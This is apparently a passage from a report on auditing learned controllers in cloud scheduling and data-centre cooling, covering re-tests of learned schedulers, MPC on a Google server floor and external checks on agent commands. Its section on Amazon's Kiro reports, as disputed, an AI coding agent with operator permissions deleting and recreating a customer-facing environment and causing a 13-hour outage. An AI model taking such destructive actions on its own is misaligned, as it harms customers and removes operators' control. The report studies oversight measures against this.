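An auditor can read SOL's limits and fallback actions. Operations staff don't need to know how an agent works to stop it and restore the server, because a standard clean-up command does both. The learned part is much harder to audit. Every server trains its own model, SmartOverclock's model changes every second, and one time in ten the agent picks a frequency at random to keep learning. To reconstruct one decision, an engineer would need the model from that second and a record of whether the choice was random.

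### Nine predictions about learned schedulers

Schedulers work above the level of a single server. They decide which jobs to run, where to run them and how many copies of a service to keep going. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, observe that after more than a decade of research, nobody uses reinforcement learning for this at scale in production. Google's Autopilot, for example, adjusts resources using recent statistics and a recommender trained by supervised learning. Researchers usually blame the conditions in real clouds, where measurements arrive late and workloads shift. The three set out to test that explanation on well-known learned schedulers:

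- DeepRM (2016) chooses which waiting jobs to start on shared machines.
- Decima (2019) schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another.
- A method by Rossi and colleagues (2019) adds, removes or resizes copies of a service as demand changes.

They wrote down nine predictions, one for each scheduler under each of three disturbances, and froze them in a dated document before running any disturbed test. This prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing which one the data favour. Each prediction was that the learned policy would do worse than a scheduler without learning. The measure was

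Δ = (cost of the scheduler without learning) − (cost of the learned policy)

where "cost" is whatever the original authors had measured, such as the average time to complete a job. A positive Δ means that the learned policy did better, so the predictions were all for a negative Δ. Each comparison used 30 pairs of runs on the same workloads, with a statistical correction for making nine comparisons at once.

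The first disturbance was delay. Both schedulers worked from old measurements, ten seconds old in the case of Rossi's method.

The second was a workload with a few extremely long jobs. For DeepRM and Rossi's method, the researchers drew job lengths from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a job lasts more than *x* times the minimum is

P = *x*^(−1.5)

One job in a thousand then lasts more than 100 times the minimum. Such a job would practically never occur under the exponential distribution that many simulators use, given the same average. Decima received a mix of jobs weighted towards the larger sizes seen in a production record from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud provider.

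The third was tampering. The researchers made small changes to the learned policy's inputs, calculated to push it towards a different action. The other scheduler received the true values.

Seven of the nine predictions were false. DeepRM and Decima stayed ahead under all three disturbances, although Decima's lead with larger jobs was borderline, at 16 wins in 30 runs. Rossi's method was ahead under delay. The predictions for its other two disturbances held, but it was already losing before any disturbance.

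The researchers examined the largest differences and found that several had other causes, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that learned policies cope well with difficult conditions.

### Weak opponents and a flawed test

Rossi's method had its largest advantage when measurements were delayed, over a simple threshold controller included with the simulator. That controller adds copies of the service when load is high and removes them when load is low. Because its measurements were ten seconds old, it kept adding copies after a shortage had ended and kept removing them after a new one had begun. The number of copies swung between the minimum and maximum, and load repeatedly reached about three times what the running copies could handle.

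Operators already know how to prevent this. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running services in a cloud, has an autoscaler that calculates

copies wanted = copies now × (measured load ÷ target load)

With four copies at 75% load and a target of 50%, the autoscaler raises the number of copies to six. It ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target and waits five minutes before removing copies, so one outdated reading does not trigger a removal. Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller and repeated the comparison. In the table, a positive Δ means that Rossi's method cost less.

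| Condition | Against the simulator's threshold controller | Against the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Some very long service times | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Tampered inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The advantage under delay shrank to about a fortieth of its original size. It never exceeded 62 across eight configurations of the new controller, and with a target load of 60% or more the Kubernetes-style controller won even under delay. The simple controller was the stronger opponent in the other three conditions, so a baseline can perform well in ordinary tests and still fail badly under the one disturbance that matters.

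DeepRM's lead under delay came largely from how the test program handled outdated instructions. When the competing scheduler chose an action based on old data, the program often did nothing instead. This happened in 68.6% of the disturbed steps, so jobs piled up. When the researchers changed the program to start the first job that fitted, DeepRM still won, but its lead fell by 63%.

The Decima paper reported a 21% improvement over carefully tuned rules on a real cluster of 25 machines. That comparison can't be repeated with the released code, which contains a simulator and some simpler schedulers. The best conventional scheduler in the released evaluation divides the machines between jobs in a fixed way, and Khilji and colleagues found that Decima improved on it by 3.0%. They also wrote a scheduler that favours the job with the least work remaining, which they describe as a stronger baseline.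 Decima beat this new scheduler by wider margins than it beat the fixed division, so the new scheduler seems to have been the weaker of the two in these tests.

Decima's result also depended on how long the delay was. When the delay was a quarter of the main setting, the fixed division won 24 of 30 runs.

### What the re-test means for learned policies

The results show that the usual comparisons cannot settle whether learned policies are robust or whether real conditions have kept them out of production. The researchers tested three methods, two of them developed by overlapping groups of authors, in simulators that leave out much of what slows down a real cloud, such as programs competing for the same hardware. None of the methods they were compared with used a learned forecast, so the re-test does not show whether a separated design would have done better.

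Rossi's method continues to learn while it runs. When the researchers froze a trained copy, its cost roughly tripled, from 204.1 to 608.9, and under delay it went from beating the threshold controller by a wide margin to losing to it. Freezing a model is a natural way to audit it before approval, but this frozen copy was a poor guide to the system in service.

Tampering with DeepRM's inputs changed its preferred action in about 70% of the situations tested but hardly affected the total cost. An operator who watched only the total cost would have had little sign of the tampering. The researchers suspected that DeepRM had many nearly equivalent actions to choose from, but reducing the number of visible jobs from ten to three did not make it more vulnerable, and the cause remains unknown.

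Combining several measures into one number can hide other problems too. The published cost function for Rossi's method gives a weight of 0.90 to meeting service targets, 0.09 to resources and 0.01 to the number of changes. In undisturbed runs, the learned policy made about 1,500 changes per test window and the threshold controller made 56. With a weight of 0.01, this difference barely affects the total, but every change on a real system is another chance for something to go wrong. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold controller's lead grew about fivefold. They recommend reporting service failures, overload and the number of changes separately.

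### Amazon's Kiro and the December 2025 interruption

SOL's agents can only adjust the settings their developers gave them, and a learned scheduler chooses from a fixed set of actions. A language-model agent writes its own commands, so its permissions largely determine what it can do. Security agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions in industrial control, but cloud operators already let these models change live systems.

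The best-known case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report from early 2026, based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro resolve a problem without intervening. According to Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment of a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and did not need a second person to review their changes.

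Amazon disputes the conclusion. It publicly blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Jacobs had reported that three employees linked an earlier disruption to Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

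The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible. A badly configured role can explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but Kiro may still have chosen to delete it. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro made the change. A person with the same permissions could have made it too, but finding out how often an engineer would have chosen deletion as a repair would require a record of similar repairs by people and by agents.

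Outsiders cannot settle the matter from public evidence. The news reports repeat the same newspaper investigation, so having several of them adds little confirmation, and TechRadar notes that AWS never released its internal report on the cause. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, accordingly describes the central claims as reported or alleged. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which suggests that it saw a weakness in how that access was controlled.

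### Executing a change or drafting one

Peer review moves an agent towards drafting changes that a fixed process then carries out. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a cost-reporting tool. If the agent can execute commands itself, it might delete the tool's environment and start building a new one, taking the tool offline before anyone reads the log.

If the agent can only draft changes, it writes the proposed configuration to a file and has no permission to delete anything. A conventional program compares the file with the running system and lists the differences, including "delete 1 environment". A written rule stops any deletion in production until a second engineer approves it. After approval, the program applies the change to a test copy, then to one region, and halts if an error check fails.

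This arrangement has much of the benefit of a separated design. The model's output is text that people can inspect, and readable rules determine what happens to it. The log records who approved each change, so an engineer can tell whether the draft was bad, the reviewer missed something or the program applied it wrongly. However, a draft cannot be scored against a later measurement, as a forecast can. The strength of the process therefore depends on the written rules and on how well the reviewer judges whether a change is good.

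An agent's error can still reach a live system when the agent only gives advice and a person acts on it, as happened at Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved in one incident, and said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

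The wider role of AI in those incidents is disputed. An internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that reference was removed before the meeting. Fortune (2026) quotes a later statement in which Amazon called the cause of the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user error spread too far. This does not fit easily with the earlier explanation about an agent's bad advice. Both statements support limiting how far any single change can reach, whoever or whatever proposed it.

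### Checking each command from outside

Review takes time. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, notes that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. The alternative of letting the agent run has its own arithmetic. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports an example from AWS chief executive Matt Garman, in which an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps. The chance that it completes 1,000 steps without one is

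0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or slightly more than the 35% that Garman gave. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. An agent may in fact be able to correct a typing mistake, though probably not the deletion of a database without a backup.

Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a service released in preview in December 2026. It checks every command an agent sends to a tool and blocks any that breaks an approved rule. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that the check runs outside the agent, so the agent cannot alter or bypass it. By default, agents have no access to tools or networks, and the customer decides which connections to allow. A language model drafts the rules from company documents and past activity. Software then uses formal logic to check the rules for conflicts and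 for routes to resources that the agent should not reach. Before approving a new rule, staff can see which past commands it would have blocked.

The logical method covers more than ordinary testing because it examines every possibility in a model of the system instead of a sample. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports AWS's caveat that a proof applies only to the rules and the system the customer has described. A rule against deleting production environments would have stopped the action attributed to Kiro. If the customer had forgotten that rule, or had granted an exception as broad as the misconfigured role, the command would have passed. The check can also approve an unwise command that the rules permit, such as shutting down half the copies of a service shortly before a busy period.

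Greenlight is too new to have a public record of failures it has prevented or missed. One early user, the mortgage software company LoanLogics, wants it to provide an audit trail showing the reason for each decision. A record of the command, the rule and the result would at least come from outside the agent. The agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because the model that issued the command also generated them, and they may not describe what led to it.

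## Cooling a Google server floor with a learned model and an explicit optimiser

A conventional controller can be an optimiser instead of a list of rules. Engineers specify a quantity to minimise and a set of limits, and at every step a program searches for the commands that should minimise it, according to a model of the equipment, which engineers can train on data. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google tried this on the server floor of a large data centre. The program used three hours of experiments to learn how the floor responds to its fans and valves, and then took over the cooling.

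"Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control" describes its method as reinforcement learning because the program explores and learns from the results. The design still separates prediction from control, because the learned model only predicts temperatures and pressures, and an explicit optimiser chooses the cooling settings.

### The floor and its PID controllers

Server racks stand in rows, with cold air in the aisle on one side and the servers' hot exhaust in the aisle on the other. Dozens of air handling units draw in the hot air, cool it with chilled water and blow it back into the cold aisles. Each unit has two controls, its fan speed and its water valve opening. Google wants to keep the cold aisles near a target temperature and maintain a small pressure difference that pushes cold air through the servers, while using as little fan power and chilled water as possible. A separate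 plant chills the water, and Google built other learned controls for it.

A PID controller on each unit already did this job. It regulated the temperature of the air leaving the unit rather than in the aisle, because aisle temperature responds slowly and depends on several units at once. Because the controllers worked independently, some units could end up at full power while their neighbours did little, and a supervisory program had to rebalance them. Setting up and testing the controls on a new floor typically took weeks.

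### A model from three hours of random adjustments

The learned model is a linear equation:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here *t* counts steps of 30 seconds. The list *x* holds the measurements to predict, which are the pressure differences, the cold-aisle temperatures, and the temperatures of the air entering and leaving each unit. The list *u* holds the fan speeds and valve openings. The list *d* holds conditions that the cooling system can't change, namely the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of coefficients. One entry in *B*₁ gives the change in one temperature 30 seconds after a valve opens one percentage point further. The real physics isn't linear, but a linear approximation was good enough near normal operating conditions.

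With dozens of units and even more sensors, an unrestricted model would have had too many coefficients to learn in three hours. The team used the floor plan to remove most of these coefficients. In the model, the temperature in a cold aisle depends only on recent temperatures and fan speeds around at most six of the closest units. The pressure depends only on conditions around the ten closest. Locations with the same layout share coefficients.

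Google had plenty of records from the PID controllers, but these had kept the floor so steady that the records contained little about other settings. The program therefore produced its own data by moving every fan and valve at random:

u[t+1] = max(m, min(M, u[t] + v))

The random number *v* lies between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is the largest change allowed in one step, and *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest settings allowed. The team based *m* and *M* on past operation, so the program could try new combinations of settings but no extreme values. The program fitted the coefficients by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors. Once in control, it updated them only when a reading differed from its prediction by more than twice the typical error, because long stretches of steady data would otherwise have outweighed the informative readings.

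### Planning again every 30 seconds

At each step, the optimiser looks for the sequence of fan speeds and valve openings that minimises

J = Σ q(x − s)² + Σ r(u − m)²

where *s* is the setpoint for the measurement *x*, and *m* is again the lowest setting allowed for the control *u*. The sums cover every air handling unit and every step of the plan. The weight *q* determines how much a deviation from the setpoint counts, with separate values for temperature and pressure, and *r* does the same for the use of fans and water. The plan must also satisfy four conditions:

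- Every setting stays between *m* and *M*.
- No setting changes by more than Δ from one step to the next.
- The measurements follow the learned equation.
- The servers' power use and the water temperature stay at their latest values.

This list includes no temperature limit, so the optimiser may choose a plan that overheats an aisle, despite the penalty for doing so. The weight *q*, the restricted settings and the accuracy of the model protect against overheating.

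A plan contains about 1,200 numbers. The program carries out only the first step, discards the rest, and plans again 30 seconds later from new measurements. This repeated planning defines model-predictive control (MPC) and limits how long the program acts on a wrong forecast.

A version with one valve and a plan of one step shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that an aisle is 0.5 °C above its setpoint, the valve is at its lowest setting, and the learned model is

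next deviation = 0.9 × (deviation now) − 0.02 × (extra valve opening in percentage points)

If *q* is 1 and *r* is 0.0001, opening the valve by 22.5 points would remove the deviation entirely and give an objective value of 0.051. Opening it by 18 points would leave 0.09 °C and give the minimum value, 0.041. But if Δ is 10 points, the program can open the valve by only 10, and it predicts that 0.25 °C will remain. Thirty seconds later, the sensor reads 0.30 °C above the setpoint. The next plan starts from that reading, and the log can record both the forecast error of 0.05 °C and that the limit on changes restricted the valve opening.

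### Three sets of training data

The team trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and used each version to control the floor's cooling for about a day. The figures below measure fan and water use in the units of the optimiser's formula, and cover only times when temperature and pressure were close to their setpoints.

| Source of the training data | Amount | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
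| Random exploration | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Records of the PID controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| The optimiser's own choices while learning | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration but produced a worse model. The PID controllers had always kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could fit the records by learning that offset without learning what the valves do. When the team included all the data, cooling cost almost the same with either model (115.9 and 116.6), but the floor stayed further from its setpoints with the model trained on records.

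The third model learned through certainty equivalence. At each step, the program treated its current model as correct, chose the best command according to that model, and learned from the result. Lazic and colleagues point out that this approach can settle on a wrong model.

The incoming water was warmer during the third test. In NIPS's reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked how much this affected the comparison. The paper splits the results by water temperature and server load, and in all four combinations the third model cost between 18% and 31% more than the exploratory one. Warmer water is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

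### The saving over PID control

The team compared one day of MPC with a week of PID control, using the same setpoints. Costs are in the same units as before.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
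| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 |

PID control was cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. MPC was cheaper in all other conditions, and it saved the most when cooling was hardest.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, credit the experiment with "a rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction". The 2018 paper doesn't give that figure, but the last row of the table produces it:

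(142.2 − 116.7) ÷ 142.2 ≈ 17.9%

The baseline is local PID control on one server floor, and the "cost" is a weighted sum of squares, not an amount of money. Squaring penalises dividing work unevenly. Two fans at 50 points above their minimum add 5,000 to the sum, while one at 100 points above and one at its minimum add 10,000. The PID controllers tended to produce this imbalance, and nobody had designed them to minimise the sum.

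The cost saving was smaller. MPC with the same setpoints cost 94% as much as PID control. A version that regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly cost 90.7% as much, partly because it could run the floor at slightly higher values. Lazic and colleagues estimate the potential saving at about 9% of the floor's cooling costs, but caution that a precise figure would need longer experiments. The comparison with PID excludes about a quarter of the data, recorded when temperature or pressure was away from its setpoint.

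### What an engineer can inspect

If an aisle is too warm, an engineer can start with the forecast errors, because the program makes a new prediction for every sensor every 30 seconds. A large error at one location suggests a faulty sensor, a blocked airway or a bad coefficient. If the forecasts were accurate, the optimiser selected settings that were predicted to leave the aisle too warm, and the engineer then checks which limits were active. If a valve was already at *M*, the unit could not cool any further. If no limit was active, the weights probably penalise the use of cooling too heavily relative to high temperatures, and someone can change them without retraining the model.

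The linear equation also makes one check more conclusive than it would be with a large neural network. Opening a valve should lower the temperature nearby, so an engineer can run the model with one valve 10 points further open and see whether the predicted temperature falls. In a linear model, those 10 points change the prediction by the same amount whatever the other readings are, so one run is enough. A neural network might pass the check in some conditions and fail it in others. Single coefficients are harder to interpret because each valve has five, one for each past step, and a strange value in one may compensate for another. After several minutes, some of a valve's effect on an aisle also comes through the aisle's neighbours.

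The choice of a particular command is even harder to explain. A fan may run at 62% because a unit three rows away has reached its limit and the optimiser has shared out the work. An engineer could recompute a PID command by hand, but not 1,200 connected numbers. The engineer can, however, rerun the optimisation with one limit removed and see what changes. This requires a record of the coefficients used at the time, because the program keeps updating them.

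Joint control also lets a fault spread further. A badly tuned PID controller mostly affects its own unit, whereas one model and one optimiser command every unit on the floor, and an error in the shared coefficients recurs wherever the layout is the same. The team modelled the median of each local group of sensors so that a single failed sensor would have little influence, but did not report a test with deliberately broken sensors or commands. The two inferior models give some indication of the effects of a fault, since both kept the floor near its setpoints most of the time and mainly wasted power and water.

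### How an optimiser finds its model's mistakes

When a separated design uses an optimiser, the optimiser compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. An action can have the best prediction because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. A simple rule largely avoids this weakness.

Suppose there are three possible fan settings on a busy afternoon. The costs include a penalty for warm aisles.

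| Fan setting | True cost | Predicted by model 1 | Predicted by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 106 | 120 |
| Medium | 104 | 110 | 124 |
| Low | 110 | 98 | 130 |

Model 1 overestimates the cost of two settings by 6 and underestimates the cost of the third by 12, so its errors average zero. The optimiser picks the third setting, which has a predicted cost of 98 but a true cost of 110. Choosing at random would have cost less than 105 on average. Model 2 has much larger errors, but they are the same for every setting, so the optimiser picks the best setting.

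The problem grows with the number of options. If a model greatly overestimates how well one setting in a thousand will perform, an optimiser that compares all thousand will choose that setting almost every time, while a rule that picks settings for other reasons will rarely choose it. Azure's VM allocator limited the damage from such errors by giving predictions little influence over its choices.

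Optimistic errors show up in the log. After the low setting has cost 110 instead of the predicted 98, the program can use the error of 12 to correct the model. But pessimistic errors can last indefinitely. Suppose a third model predicts 112 for the high setting and is exactly right about the other two. The optimiser picks the medium setting, which costs 104 as predicted. It never tries the high setting, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the logged costs would find no errors, although the plant's cost was 4 more each time than it would have been on the high setting. This is a feedback loop in a separated design, and it may be why the model trained on the optimiser's own choices did so badly on Google's floor.

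Engineers have several ways to limit the problem. Lazic and colleagues restricted the settings to a range that the exploration had covered. Schoellig and colleagues describe MPC methods that estimate how uncertain the model is and stay further from the limits when uncertainty is higher. Engineers can also restrict how quickly equipment may change while keeping most of the energy saving. Jadhav and Liu simulated the liquid cooling of Frontier, a US supercomputer, and found that such restrictions reduced the saving from 30.1% to 27.8%. None of these measures can make up for a model that is poor throughout. Jadhav and Liu also cite a 2014 study in which rule-based control did better than MPC once the uncertainty in the model exceeded about 67%.

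### Learning a model or a policy: the linear case

Theorists have compared learning a model with learning a policy in a simple setting called the linear quadratic regulator. The system follows

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t] + w[t]

where *x* is a list of *n* quantities that describe the system, *u* is a list of *d* controls, and *w* is random noise. The cost is a sum of squares, much like Google's, but there are no limits on the controls. The best policy then has the form *u* = *Kx*, where *K* is a table of fixed numbers.

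*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two ways to find *K* from *N* trial runs of *T* steps each. The model-based method applies random commands, estimates *A* and *B* by least squares, and calculates *K* as if the estimates were exact. The other method, policy gradient, tries a *K* with small random variations in the commands and shifts *K* towards the variations that lowered the cost, without estimating *A* or *B*.

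The table shows how the excess cost over the best possible *K* grows when *N* is large, leaving out constant factors. Policy gradient works better with a baseline, a reference value that helps separate the effect of a good action from luck. Tu and Recht assumed the two better baselines were known exactly. This favours policy gradient, because in practice a program has to estimate them.

| Method | Excess cost |
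|---|---|
| Learned model | at most *nd*/*N* |
| Policy gradient, knowing how each action compares with the average | at least *nd*²/*N* |
| Policy gradient, knowing the expected cost from each state | at least *Tn*²*d*/*N* |
| Policy gradient, with a simple baseline | at least *T*²*n*³*d*/*N* |

With 10 quantities, 5 controls and runs of 20 steps, these formulas differ from the first by factors of 5, 200 and 40,000. The true ratios depend on constants the formulas omit, but the factor of 5 grows with the number of controls, and the other two grow with the size of the system and the length of the runs. Tu and Recht also proved that no method of this general kind can improve on *nd*/*N* by more than a constant factor.

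A likely reason for the gap is that the model-based method learns from how all *n* quantities responded at every step of a run, while policy gradient learns mainly from the total cost that followed. The model-based method also benefits because the cost is almost flat near the best *K*, so a small error in *K* raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the error. Small errors in the model therefore do little harm here, unlike the large error about one action in the fan example.

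The result depends on strong assumptions. The system must be stable without control, the objective must not penalise use of the controls, and the controls must be able to cancel the system's own movement in a single step. The runs have a fixed length, so the analysis does not address whether a controller calculated from a slightly wrong model could become unstable over time. Most importantly, the true system is linear, so the model can become exactly right with enough data.

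Google's server floor breaks several of the theorem's assumptions, since its fans use power, its controls have limits and its physics isn't linear. Many researchers expect learned policies to perform better eventually in such cases, because a policy isn't limited by the errors that remain in a simplified model. The theorem doesn't address this expectation, because its model has no such errors. It does support learning a model when data are scarce, as they were on the server floor.

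### Training a predictor for good decisions

In the fan example, model 2 had larger forecast errors than model 1 but led to a better decision. This is an argument for decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor on the cost of the decisions it produces. The training program must calculate how a small change in each coefficient would alter the optimiser's command, and how that change would alter the cost. It then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the cost.

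Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used a related method to heat a house. They trained a model inside an optimiser to minimise

(error in predicted temperature)² + λ × (planned heating power − power the old controller used)²

with λ set to 1,000. Earlier work on the same family of methods had found that training on temperature alone gave better forecasts and worse control. The team saw a similar problem in its own tests. Some versions predicted the temperature more accurately but seemed to greatly underestimate the effect of the heating, which is the one thing a heating controller most needs to know. The team chose a version with an average temperature error of 0.64 °C.

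The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction with the energy it saves. It gives the example of a study that reports a model's accurate forecasts of server use but does not measure the resulting energy savings.

Decision-focused training also makes the system harder to run and audit. It ties a predictor to one controller and one objective, so several managers could no longer share a forecast as they do at Azure. It also weakens the simplest audit of a predictor, which is to compare its forecasts with later measurements. Model 2 would fail that audit even though its forecasts lead to perfect decisions. A mixed formula like the one for the house keeps the forecast at least roughly tied to something an engineer can measure.

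### MPC and reinforcement learning on the same plant

A district cooling plant chills water for a group of buildings and can store some in a tank when electricity is cheap, to use later. In *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC*, Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023) simulated one week at a plant with up to seven chillers and compared three controllers. The learned policy directly set the number of active chillers and four flow rates. Model predictive control (MPC) set the same five values by optimising over the next 24 hours.

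| | Written rules | Learned policy | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | $3,308 | $2,752 | $2,709 |
| Typical error in meeting the cooling load | below 0.001 kW | 1.85 kW | 61 kW |
| Changes in the number of active chillers | 45 | 114 | 65 |
| Computing time per decision | under 0.001 s | 0.32 s | 27 s |

The learned policy saved about 17% compared with the rules and MPC saved about 18%, a difference of $43, which is too small to favour either design. The simulation gave MPC perfect forecasts of weather, load and prices, and a perfect model of the equipment, which it would not have in a real plant. The policy received only current conditions and a running average of past prices. MPC missed the required cooling load by 61 kW in a typical step, nearly 5% of the average load, and the cost comparison does not adjust for this.

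The number of chiller changes depended largely on whether the designers had tried to limit them. Frequent switching shortens a chiller's life. An early version of the MPC controller switched extremely often, so the team added a step to smooth its plans. The policy's training included no penalty for switching. According to one passage in the paper, the policy switched less often than the rules, but the paper's counts are 114 changes for the policy and 45 for the rules.

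Further training didn't reliably improve the policy, so the team tested successive versions in the simulator and kept the 26th. When MPC switched too often, the designers could fix this by adding a readable step. Guo and colleagues found no comparable procedure for fixing a policy that performs badly, and say their design choices came from considerable experimentation.

Mulayim and colleagues compared two controllers that adjusted a heat pump's thermostat in an occupied house in Indiana, running each for a month. One used a fixed model that engineers had fitted in advance. The other was a model predictive controller (MPC) whose model and cost weights changed every night in response to new data, which places it between a learned predictor with a separate controller and a learned policy that acts directly.

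After adjustment for the weather, the fixed MPC used 18.1% less energy than a constant setpoint, and the learning version used 20.9% less. Each had only 23 usable days, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 4% to 31% for the fixed MPC and from 3% to 38% for the learning version. Some of the learning version's saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C compared with 19.1 °C under the fixed MPC, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. After the team also adjusted for indoor temperature, the fixed MPC saved 11.3% and the learning version 8.0%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant under either adjustment. The tests also took place in different winters.

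During the month, one parameter in the learning version's model drifted until it was negative. The parameter represents the area through which sunlight warms the house, so a negative value implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. Because the parameter has a physical meaning, an engineer could easily recognise the error. The controller did not try different temperatures to gather information, so its data could not correct the mistake. The optimiser's own data on Google's floor had a similar limitation. The heating power that the controller planned also differed from the power that the thermostat delivered. The house still saved energy, so a model can be physically wrong and still be useful.

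The learning version needed less engineering. The team estimated that setting up another house would take four days of installation with either controller, then five days of control work for the fixed MPC and two for the learning version. Mulayim and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC saved more than 50% of energy and a learned policy saved 48%. Controller failures there often came from communication errors between the software and the building's equipment, which can affect either design.

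## Google's cooling plants: from advice to direct control

The chilled water that cools a server floor comes from a separate plant of chillers, cooling towers and pumps. A chiller, like a large refrigerator, moves heat from one loop of water to another, and a cooling tower releases that heat outdoors by evaporation. Google and DeepMind, its AI research company, have applied learned models to these plants since about 2014. At first the models only advised operators, but from 2018 they sent commands themselves. By 2022 a version of the system had run the cooling plants of two commercial sites outside Google.

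### Advice to operators

Google's early work on the problem used a model that only made predictions. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on operating records to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means cooling, electrical losses and other overheads add 10% to the computers' consumption. The network's average error was 0.004.

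*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that turned such predictions into advice. It had three groups of networks. One predicted the future PUE, which the system used to recommend settings. The other two predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour, which the system used to check that those settings would keep the site within its operating limits. Operators reviewed the recommendations and changed the settings themselves.

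### The 40% claim

Evans and Gao reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. The second figure is smaller because cooling is only part of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.085 and reduce the building's total electricity use by about 1.4%.

Their evidence was one graph of a "typical day" at one live data centre. PUE fell sharply when operators started following the recommendations and rose again when they stopped. This is reasonable evidence that the system had some effect, since a slow change in the equipment would not have reversed when the operators stopped. It is poor evidence for the size of the effect, because Evans and Gao didn't give the number of days tested, the variation between them or the weather. They also wrote "up to 40 percent" in one place and that the system achieved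 40% consistently in another. They promised to publish the details.

Jadhav and Liu write that critics have faulted the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, and they attribute this criticism to Lazic and colleagues, who built the server-floor controller. But where Lazic and colleagues introduce the DeepMind work, they raise no such objection and credit it with demonstrating that machine learning can improve PUE. The criticism is fair whoever made it first, because an outsider could not repeat the test from a company's web article. Six years after the claim, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) still cited a company web article for the data centre system. The 40% figure is best read as a company's report of a good result at one site.

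### Commands every five minutes

The operators who used the advice told DeepMind they had learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of many possible actions and sends the best permitted one to the plant. It makes 288 decisions a day, far more than an operator could sensibly review one by one.

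Removing the operator from each decision also removed a check, and Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two of them apply before a command takes effect:

- **Uncertainty estimates.** The program calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- **Two-layer verification.** The program checks its chosen action against limits that the operators have defined. The control system in the building then checks the command again, against its own limits.

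The second layer helps because a software fault in the cloud, or a wrong entry in the cloud's list, does not change the building's own list. A command can still pass both checks and be a poor choice, for example if every setpoint is within its limits but the combination is wrong for a humid afternoon.

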